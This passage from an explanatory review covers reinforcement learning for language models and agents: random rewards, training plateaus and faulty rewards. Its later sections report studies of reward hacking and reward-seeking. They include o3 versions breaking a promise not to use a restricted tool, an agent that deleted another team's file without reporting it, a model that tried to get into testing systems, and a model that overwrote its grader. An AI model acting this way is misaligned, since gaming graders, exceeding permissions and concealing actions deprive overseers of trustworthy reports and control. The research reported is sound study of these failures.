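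Yan and colleagues then looked for where in the network retrieval begins. When they restored part of layers 18 to 20 to its state before training, accuracy on a set of "leaked" MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. But they had counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so undoing part of the training would probably lower accuracy on these questions whatever the model had learned. They also treated another test, MinervaMath, as leaked because its scores rose sharply, although Qwen could finish only one of its 272 questions in the completion test by Wu and colleagues.

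A more selective test avoids some of this circularity. Yan and colleagues trained a detector for signs of memorisation inside the network and weakened the suspected neurons only when it found those signs. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 and left scores on two newer tests unchanged. The result supports memorisation as part of the explanation, but the other 109 answers remained correct.

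### Whether stronger models gain more

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which random rewards do less damage to a model that is already good at the task. They measure damage by comparing the total advantage that correct attempts receive under random rewards with what they would receive under correct ones. If c of G attempts are right, the expected damage, before GRPO's rescaling, is

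c(G − c) / G

With 16 attempts, this is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are right, so damage falls with strength only for models that already solve more than half the attempts. The formula also can't explain a gain in test scores. Under random rewards, correct attempts have an average advantage of zero, and the "damage" is all the learning signal that correct rewards would have supplied. A stronger model loses less because it had less to learn from that question.

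The experiments support the explanation somewhat better than the formula does. Random rewards helped R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed to make similar gains. Shao and colleagues did get gains from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but more slowly. The gains in the first two models show that the effect is not unique to the Qwen-Math models. They don't rule out leaked questions as the cause, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama and the model whose solutions the distilled Llama learned from showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

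### Same attempts, same rewards, different learners

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) avoids the leak and separates the quality of the attempts from the model that learns from them. It tests saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, from different points in the model's original training, on newly generated school maths problems.

| Attempts written by | Model trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
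|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

*Results of 16 runs per row with random rewards, with gains in points*

The earlier version comes from the end of general pre-training. The later one had also trained briefly on a more selective mixture of data, a stage called mid-training. For each set of attempts, both versions received the same texts and random rewards, and the later one gained more. The number of right answers rewarded by luck was identical, so it can't explain why the later version gained more.

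In the second row, nearly all of the average gain comes from a single run that rose by 66.5 points. The comparison on the later version's attempts, 13.7 points against 2.9, is therefore more reliable.

Mao and colleagues explain the results in terms of reachability, the highest average performance a starting model can attain with a permitted set of methods and a fixed training budget. Two models with the same score can differ in reachability. The average gain from random rewards is a lower limit on how much a model can improve without being told which answers are right.

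They found three stages during OLMo-2's original training. Very early on, even correct rewards raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random ones added 4.3. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5% accuracy. Across twelve versions from mid-training, however, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10. These swings may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no gain in the finished OLMo2-7B, although they also used different test problems.

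In another experiment, the training questions consisted of random tokens and had no right answer. With an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned new mathematics from random tokens, so training must have made it better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues allow that it may have learned only a more reliable way of producing answers.

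Reachability describes this potential but does not explain how random updates realize it. Its most striking figures also come from the best of many runs. Picking the best run requires an answer key, so someone with only random rewards could not tell which of the 16 runs reached 80%.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of the cap. The explanations are also compatible, since remembered answers, a habit of writing code and a better grasp of the answer format can all be present in a model before training. Models also improved on newly generated problems, so remembered answers cannot be the only source of the gains.

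### Judging a reward by the score it produces

These results cast doubt on higher test scores as evidence of a good reward, more than on the need for one. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised Qwen's score by only 7.7 points more than random ones did, so most of the rise isn't evidence that the reward was good. For OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training, the difference was about 75 points. How much a correct reward adds depends on what the starting model can already do and on whether the test measures anything new.

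Researchers can therefore credit their reward for gains that are due to a property of the model. Shao and colleagues retested two published training methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but gave most other models no gain. The problem could be widespread, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi used a Qwen model. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with a meaningless reward as a control. Comparing the trained model with a well-prompted starting model, and using a test newer than the model, would catch other false gains.

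In all of these experiments, the models answered each question in a single response, rather than acting over many steps as an agent would. The questions were maths problems and, in some of the OLMo-2 runs, short programming or lookup questions. An agent that almost never completes its task probably has less hidden ability for random rewards to bring out. But it may still have useful habits, such as writing valid tool calls, that training could strengthen under almost any reward, so a random-reward control would be informative for agents too.

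## Plateaus ended by changing the learner and not the reward

When a new algorithm or network ends a plateau under the same reward function, the old learner was failing to use available information. Such experiments are the strongest evidence against the general claim that agents improve little until their rewards improve.

### Steps too large for the data

PPO runs the current policy in many parallel copies of the environment to collect a batch of experience. It then goes over that batch several times, adjusting the network a little each time, and repeats the cycle. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) treats each full cycle as one step. The size of the step is how far the policy moves before it collects new data. The noise in the step is the difference between the change estimated from the batch and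 the change that would really raise the average reward.

They compare PPO with a much simpler problem, finding the lowest point of a bowl when every measurement of the slope contains a random error. The height of the bowl is the sum of the squares of 50 numbers, x, and each step moves x to

x − η(2x + noise)

where η is the step size. The slope, 2x, shrinks near the bottom, but the noise does not, so the point never settles. With the noise level that the researchers chose, its average squared distance from the bottom levels off at

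9η / (4(1 − η))

A step size of 0.9 leaves the point about 4.5 units from the bottom, and 0.1 leaves it 0.5 away. A step size of 0.003 would eventually bring it within 0.08, but so slowly that about 16% of the original distance remains after 300 steps.

PPO behaved in the same way on a task with 512 simulated robot bodies. The researchers controlled the step size by changing how strongly the algorithm held the policy close to its recent versions. With a weak hold, the success rate levelled off early even though the policy was still changing a lot with each update. Strengthening the hold on a stalled policy made it start improving at once, and it reached the level of runs that had used the strong hold from the start. Weakening the hold on a good policy made it fall to the lower plateau. The reward and the network stayed the same throughout, so the step size caused the plateau and changing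 it ended the plateau. Tuning the ordinary learning rate, which sets the size of the small adjustments within a cycle, could not make up for a hold that was much too weak.

Collecting more data per update also helps, because averaging over more attempts reduces the noise. In Kinetix, a large family of physics puzzles, an agent trained with the standard set-up of about 2,000 parallel environments stopped improving after fewer than ten billion interactions and then got worse. With over a million parallel environments, the agent kept improving up to a trillion interactions. The larger runs also screened more puzzles for suitable difficulty, but extra screening alone did not prevent the plateau.

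Beukman and colleagues limit their analysis to tasks with frequent rewards. Smaller steps would not help a policy that has never earned a reward.

### Speed and final level

A learner that takes small steps looks worse early in training, which makes short comparisons misleading. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe performance after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve:

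performance = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two learners start at 20%, both with a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 1 unit, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and a C_mid of 4. After 1 unit of compute, the first is at 40% and the second at 32%. They are equal after 5 units, and after 16 the second is at 68% and the first at 58%.

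Khatri and colleagues show a pair of curves that cross like this and recommend raising the ceiling first and improving speed afterwards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this work, the study used more than 400,000 GPU hours on language models, mainly for maths and code. Model size had the largest effect. A larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match and then pass an 8-billion-parameter one. Beukman and colleagues note that larger batches also raised the ceiling, as their account of noise would suggest.

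### Four layers and sixty-four

A deeper network can also end a plateau, even when the agent almost never receives the task's reward. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals, some of them in mazes. The reward is 1 when the robot is close to the goal and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning, learns without this reward by treating positions that the robot reached later in an attempt as if they had been goals.

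The critic contains two networks. One converts a situation and an action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a goal. The closer the two lists are, the higher the score f. For each situation and action, the critic has to pick out a position that really came later in the same attempt from a set of positions from other attempts. Its loss is

−log(e^f for the true position / sum of e^f over all candidates)

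If the true position scores −1 and three others score −3, the critic gives it a 71% probability, and the loss is 0.34. Training lowers the loss by moving matching lists together and the others apart. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly with the goal it has to reach.

This can replace the reward because, when the agent is rewarded only at the goal, the value of an action is the discounted probability of being at the goal later. Failed attempts also contain information about where actions lead.

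| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, U-shaped maze | 11 | 286 |
| Four-legged robot, longer U-shaped maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Robot arm pushing an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |

*Average number of time steps spent near the goal, out of 1,000*

In the first maze, the robot has to walk away from the goal to get round a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high values to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even with the wall in between, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the route through the maze. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* includes videos of the shallow network failing and the deep one finding its way.

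Extra parameters do not explain the improvement, since an 8-layer network beat much wider 4-layer ones in all three environments where the team compared depth with width. To see whether the deeper network did better only because it collected better data, they trained a deep and a shallow learner on the same experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network had collected the experience, but both did badly when a shallow network had. Depth therefore helped the agent both explore and learn from what it found.

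The algorithm mattered as much as the depth. SAC and TD3, two standard methods, train a critic to predict the immediate reward plus its own estimate of future reward. Versions of both gained nothing or got worse with more than four layers. Some of these versions also treated visited positions as goals, so the extra information from failed attempts cannot fully explain the difference between them and the contrastive algorithm. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that choosing among candidates, as their critic does, may suit large networks better than predicting a value. In the U-shaped mazes with the four-legged robot, SAC and the four-layer contrastive algorithm made little progress, and only the contrastive algorithm with a deep network worked. In the humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first, and the deep contrastive agent caught up but did not overtake it.

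The deeper network took about 11 hours to train in the first maze, compared with 2 for the shallow one. It also needed to collect its own experience. When training used fixed recordings instead, extra depth sharply lowered performance in two of three environments.

The comparison between 4 and 64 layers is clear evidence that the model can be the bottleneck. It doesn't contradict the narrow claim that some rewards give a learner nothing to learn from, because the contrastive algorithm had a source of information other than the reward.

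### Reasoning that ignores the puzzle

Language-model agents can stall in a way that common measurements miss. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found agents whose reasoning still varied between attempts but depended less and less on the task in front of them. They call this template collapse. Trainers often monitor the variety of a model's output, or entropy, which has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

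Z is the reasoning and X is the input. H(Z | X) is the variety in the reasoning for the same input, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much information the reasoning carries about the input. Suppose an agent has four stock paragraphs for four puzzles. If it picks a paragraph at random each time, the total variety is 2 bits, all of it among responses to the same puzzle, and the mutual information is zero. If it uses a different paragraph for each puzzle, the total is still 2 bits, but all of it is mutual information.

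The team estimated mutual information by checking which prompt in the batch made a given piece of reasoning most probable. Across their runs, the best version of this measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while entropy's correlation was slightly negative.

Their explanation compares signal with noise. Each update combines a part that comes from the reward with a part that comes from general terms, such as the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. A standard inequality limits the size of the first part:

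size of the reward part ≤ C × √(variance of the rewards)

C depends on the attempts but not on their rewards, so the general terms dominate when the rewards are nearly equal. These terms change the policy even when all the rewards in a group are identical, and that change is unrelated to solving the task.

The inequality leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can turn a tiny difference in reward into a full-sized advantage. The reward part of the gradient is then sizeable but mostly noise. The team measured substantial reward gradients on prompts with almost no variance in reward. They also found that changing the strength of the KL penalty and the variety bonus rarely restored the link between input and reasoning. This counts against those two terms as the main cause and makes noisy reward gradients more plausible.

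The remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and train only on the top prompts that together account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the trainer keeps the first two. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this raised the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9%. Other results in the paper for what seems to be the same set-up show smaller gains of 8.0 and 10.7 points. Using a larger model helped more than filtering did, as a 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.4% without it.

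The benefit of filtering also depended on the algorithm and the task. Averaged over four tasks, the gain was 6.9 points with PPO, 2.9 with DAPO and about 2.4 with GRPO. On FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice, filtering lowered GRPO's score by 5.0 points in one test. The prompts there had similar variances, so the filter mostly threw away useful data. When nearly every move on the ice was random, the variance reflected luck and filtering no longer helped.

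The researchers tested the role of variance directly by training four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The agents trained on the two quarters with the highest variance succeeded 21.1% and 19.5% of the time, and the other two succeeded 10.7% and 11.0% of the time.

Filtering changes the learner and not the reward, because the grader scores each attempt as before and the algorithm only chooses which prompts to use. Low reward variance may also be a reason to change the reward, since a milestone reward can create differences between rewards that filtering cannot.

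### Mistakes in successful attempts

An outcome reward gives credit to every step of a successful attempt, including mistakes. Many researchers blame this for agents that keep repeating useless actions. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward already discourages such mistakes on average.

Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in a share q of its attempts, and the mistake lowers the chance of success by r. If attempts without it succeed with probability s, the average reward over all attempts is s − qr. Attempts with the mistake average s − r, which is below the overall average by r(1 − q). Weighted by how often the mistake occurs, its expected advantage before GRPO's rescaling is

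−q(1 − q)r

This is negative whenever the mistake lowers the chance of success and the agent sometimes avoids it. With s at 60%, r at 30 points and q at 20%, 30% of attempts with the mistake succeed and get an advantage of +0.46, while the other 70% fail and get −0.54, so the average is −0.24. In effect, the final result is a noisy grader of the step, and its J is r, the difference in success rate between attempts without the mistake and attempts with it.

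The proof assumes that the mistake itself causes the lower success rate. A mistake that happens to be more common in easy tasks could look helpful if the algorithm compared attempts across tasks. An action that wastes time without affecting success has an r of zero, so the outcome reward doesn't discourage it.

Liu and colleagues argue that harmful repetitions survive training because the steps are so similar. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, consecutive inputs differ by little more than the latest observation, and the agent has few kinds of action to choose from. When the researchers updated the model on one step, the probabilities of actions in other steps changed too, especially when the action was the same. An update that reinforces "open the drawer" in the right situation can therefore make that action more likely in the wrong one. The researchers call this gradient coupling.

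They model the unwanted push as a constant, c, working against the correction q(1 − q)r. The correction is strongest when q, the rate of the mistake, is 50%, and weakens as q rises further. If r is 0.3 and c is 0.05, the two balance at about 21% and 79%. A mistake that starts below 79% moves towards 21%, while one that starts above 79% becomes more common until the agent always makes it. Training on good examples first can keep mistakes below 79%.

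Their remedy trains the agent both to perform actions and to classify them as good or bad. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, average success in ALFWorld rose from 80.8% to 86.5%, and success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 69.7% to 81.5%. Some of the labels came from another language model, DeepSeek V3, so the remedy changed more than the learner. GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to individual steps, reached 87.0% without the classification training.

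*Resolving Action Bottleneck* provides a cleaner test. In its Sokoban example, only 4% of what the agent writes is the action, and the rest is reasoning. The method reduces the weight of reasoning tokens in the update and increases the weight of action tokens where a frozen copy of the model is uncertain. It adds no information about which actions are right. On small sudoku puzzles, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO improved from 16.2% to 81.4%. With the usual weighting, a model three times as large reached 81.2%. The gains were much smaller in most other settings, and giving reasoning tokens no weight at all made training collapse on an online shopping task.

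### Four algorithms and three rewards

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) varied the algorithm and the reward in separate experiments. The first experiment used text adventure games and rewarded only completed quests. The short quest takes at least four steps and the long one at least eight.

| Quest and model size | Untrained | GRPO | Reinforce++ | RLOO | PPO |
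|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 1.5B | 15% | 18% | 18% | 51% | 88% |
| Long, 1.5B | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Short, 7B | 65% | 79% | 72% | 97% | 98% |
| Long, 7B | 28% | 36% | 33% | 47% | 72% |

*Success rates with the same outcome reward*

RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. Reinforce++ uses an average over the whole batch, and PPO's critic supplies a separate estimate for each token. On both quests, the small model trained with PPO did better than the large one trained with GRPO. RLOO beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons, although the guide's conclusion ranks PPO and GRPO above RLOO.

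The comparison may have favored PPO, the only algorithm for which the researchers describe a thorough search for good settings. In that search, raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01, with everything else unchanged, increased PPO's success on the short quest from 43% to 78% early in training. GRPO might also have improved with similar tuning.

The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 29% of the games before training. It compared an outcome reward with two rewards that also gave points along the way.

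| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (outcome only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

*Success on 100 new games*

The middle reward did not help with PPO, but with RLOO it worked as well as the densest one. Someone who tested it only with PPO would have blamed the reward, even though switching to RLOO added 26 points. With 100 test games, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to luck in which games were chosen, but PPO's 12-point drop from the first row to the second could be.

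In software repair, changing the reward helped. With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter model, a reward for passing every test raised the score only from 4% to 4.2%, while a reward for the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. Using tests written by language models led to scores of 7.2% and 9.3%. The evaluation had only 25 tasks, and it apparently measured the share of tests passed, the same quantity that the best reward was based on. The team didn't try PPO with the all-or-nothing reward.

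Even with the better reward, the result depended on the set-up. The agent reached 22% when it could make 40 tool calls. With a limit of 10 calls and a shorter context, training left its score at 3%, apparently under the same reward.

### Which stalls a better learner can end

A better learner can end a plateau when the reward is correct and informative but the old learner uses it badly. The robots in the PPO study received useful rewards but overshot when learning from them. The sudoku agent's reward distinguished good attempts from bad ones, but most of each update went to text that had little effect on the result.

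In these cases, attempts at the same task earn different rewards and better attempts earn higher ones, which can be checked before anyone redesigns the reward. If performance stays flat while the policy keeps changing, smaller update steps or larger batches are an easy first test. If the rewards rarely differ, as with the all-or-nothing reward for software repair, a new algorithm has much less signal to learn from, and partial credit, easier tasks or a stronger starting model are more promising.

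The maze agents learned without the reward because any position a robot reaches can serve as a goal. Software repair has no equally simple substitute for the reward. A failed repair shows what a change to the code does, but it is rarely a correct solution to another useful task.

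## What stronger models do with a faulty reward

The learners in these experiments got stuck because they used a sound reward badly. If the reward itself is faulty, a better learner earns more of it, which may improve or worsen the intended outcome. Several studies have tested this by holding a faulty reward fixed and making the model stronger.

### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They defined the outcome they wanted for each task, then trained agents on rewards that measured it wrongly. Of the nine faulty rewards, four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, four used a different measure, and one tracked traffic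 speed only near a merge.

For each reward, the team kept the algorithm the same and varied the number of parameters in the network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more of the faulty reward. As the networks grew, the intended outcome got worse under five of the nine rewards, and under four of those five it worsened abruptly at a certain size.

The team also made agents more capable in other ways. Larger networks had done no harm under one Riverraid reward, but longer training on it improved the intended outcome at first and then harmed it. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the intended outcome while the reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic task, testing more of the population gave the agent better information but made the outcome slightly worse.

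The researchers designed the faults, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail this way. Whether some of the results count as failures also depends on whose goals are used. The insulin reward measured health risk, and larger networks did reduce that risk. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the intended outcome as low cost to a patient with little money. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more, though a richer patient might prefer it for the lower health risk.

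In another Riverraid test, the faulty reward did no harm. It rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the intended goal was a high game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing more checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

### A car that stops on the ramp

The clearest abrupt change came in a task where self-driving cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks merged their cars into traffic, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway cars, which were far more numerous, never had to slow down.

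An invented example with 18 highway cars, 2 ramp cars and a journey of one kilometre shows how the two measures come apart:

| Policy | Highway cars | Ramp cars | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 seconds |
| Stop on the ramp | 25 m/s | 0 m/s | 22.5 m/s | 96 seconds |

*The second row assumes that the ramp cars take ten minutes*

A stopped car lowers the average speed by only a limited amount, because its speed cannot fall below zero, but its journey time keeps growing for as long as it waits.

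The change was probably abrupt because a partial change gains little. A car that hesitates on the ramp and then merges anyway may disrupt the highway more than one that merges smoothly. Stopping doesn't require precise driving, so the larger networks were probably better at finding this policy during training rather than at carrying it out.

Such jumps are hard to predict from smaller models. The correlation between reward and intended outcome is not a reliable warning either, since it was positive in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, including some where more capable agents did worse. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

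### Learned graders and the size of the policy

When the grader is a trained model, nobody chooses its faults. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used PPO to train a language model to maximise each smaller model's score, and scored its answers with the large one.

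The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller grader's score kept rising. This formula fitted the true score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant α reflects how much the policy gains early on, and β how quickly the grader's faults take over. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

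d = e^(α/β − 1)

and the true score there is β times d. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The true score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5, and by the time d reaches 12.2 the whole gain is gone. If β is 0.3, the peak is 3.1 and comes at a d of 10.3.

Enlarging the grader had this effect, lowering β while leaving α almost unchanged. More training data also helped, although a grader trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though the team warned that this result could depend on their settings.

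Enlarging the policy made little difference to the problem. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between measured and true scores was almost the same. The team tried only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models. The smaller policy could presumably already write answers that misled the grader, whereas in the traffic task the larger networks found a new way to exploit the reward.

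The fall in the true score also shows that random noise was not the main fault. If the grader's score were the true score plus independent noise, with both following a normal distribution, each extra point of measured reward would on average bring this much true reward:

variance of the true score / (variance of the true score + variance of the noise)

With equal variances, that is half a point. The amount is always positive, so this noise slows improvement but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the grader was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the grader may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

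Greater capability may reduce this kind of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. It also found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But Gao and colleagues cautioned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and that the curve might not hold for models that could.

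### Beliefs about the grader

Current models know enough about AI training to reason about how a grader will score them. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes its grader rewards. They call this dependence reward-seeking. A model can hack its reward without reward-seeking, for example by learning to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without any idea of a grader.

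The method of Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, starts with two copies of the same model. The team trains each copy on invented articles and papers about what graders and other parties prefer. One set of documents claims that the grader likes a certain feature and the users dislike it, and the other claims the reverse. The measure is then

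grader gap = rate of the feature in the first copy − rate in the second copy

Suppose the feature is a compact way of writing loops, and the first copy uses it 70% of the time while the second uses it 20% of the time. That is a gap of 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. The result from a single copy would be hard to interpret, because reading about a feature may be enough to bring it to mind. The team put the claims into training documents because a capable model might not believe them in a prompt, or might realise it was being tested.

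They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task.

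| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise*

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after seeing documents that said the grader rewarded finishing. The rate changed much more when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this may behave well, but only under a sound grader.

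The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes checks on models whose tendencies were already known. After gpt-oss-120b was trained to hack rewards, its gap on one coding feature rose from 33 points to 86. Kimi K2.5, which had picked up hacking more weakly, changed far less. These results suggest that the measure detects a real tendency.

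The o3 results do not isolate the effect of capability. Later versions were more capable but also had more practice at satisfying graders, and either could have increased the gap. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the finding by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it casts little doubt on the o3 measurements, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not have this effect.

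### Which traits training selects

Variety in training may explain the difference. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model in every environment, while a trick that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at first. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

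A trait can also spread without causing higher rewards. Suppose a share q of attempts mention the grader, and these score u higher on average than the rest. Before GRPO's rescaling, the expected advantage of the trait, weighted by how often it occurs, is

q(1 − q)u

This is the formula for harmful mistakes with the sign reversed. If u is 0.2, the pressure is 0.0095 when 5% of attempts have the trait and 0.05 when half do. The pressure is the same whether mentioning the grader raises the score or just tends to happen in longer, more careful attempts that score well for other reasons. In the second case, closing a loophole in the grader would not stop the trait from spreading.

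*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for telling such causes apart. It quantifies the training pressures on a trait so that researchers can measure which of them made the trait more common. Its authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training set-ups. They hope it will lead to remedies that address the cause of a bad trait, and help researchers settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

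### Cheating among frontier models

The strongest models do not cheat the most, so capability does not inevitably lead to reward hacking. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
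| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*Average over 25 scenarios, for five of the 20 models*

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least, is among the strongest available. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The three Google models in the table have widely different rates, so the developer alone doesn't determine the rate.

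Gray Swan counts other behavior as reward hacking besides tricks that fool a grader. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gupta and Joshi cite another test with a similarly wide range, in which 13 frontier models working as tool-using agents exploited automatic graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

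The UK's AI Security Institute studied cheating in its own tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden string without breaking the rules of the exercise. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. The institute concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. It adds that a constant rate of cheating can become more harmful as models improve, since a stronger model may find methods that do more damage or are harder to detect. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

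These comparisons show that a strong model can have a low rate of cheating, but they cannot isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in their training data, rewards and safety training.

### Low rates in tests and rewards in training

How often a model cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models working in teams. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem where they couldn't see teammates' work, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one.

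Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. A low rate of cheating could therefore mean that a model does what its users want, or that it has learned what evaluators reward. Højmark and colleagues' method tries to distinguish between these explanations by changing what the model believes about the grader.

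Even if a low measured rate of cheating is accurate, training can raise it. During a test the model's weights stay fixed, so a successful cheat has no effect on the next attempt. In training, a cheat that the grader accepts earns a reward, so it can become common even if it is rare at first, as the planted "python" trigger did.

A model can also become able to exploit a loophole during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that graded it. Its early tries failed and became less common, but later ones worked. The model eventually hacked the reward in 99.9% of attempts, and its real success rate was 1.2%. Similarly, Cursor attributed some of Composer's workarounds to the model's growing skill.

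### When more capability helps

With a correct but rare reward, a stronger starting model helps because it succeeds more often and so gives training more to reinforce.

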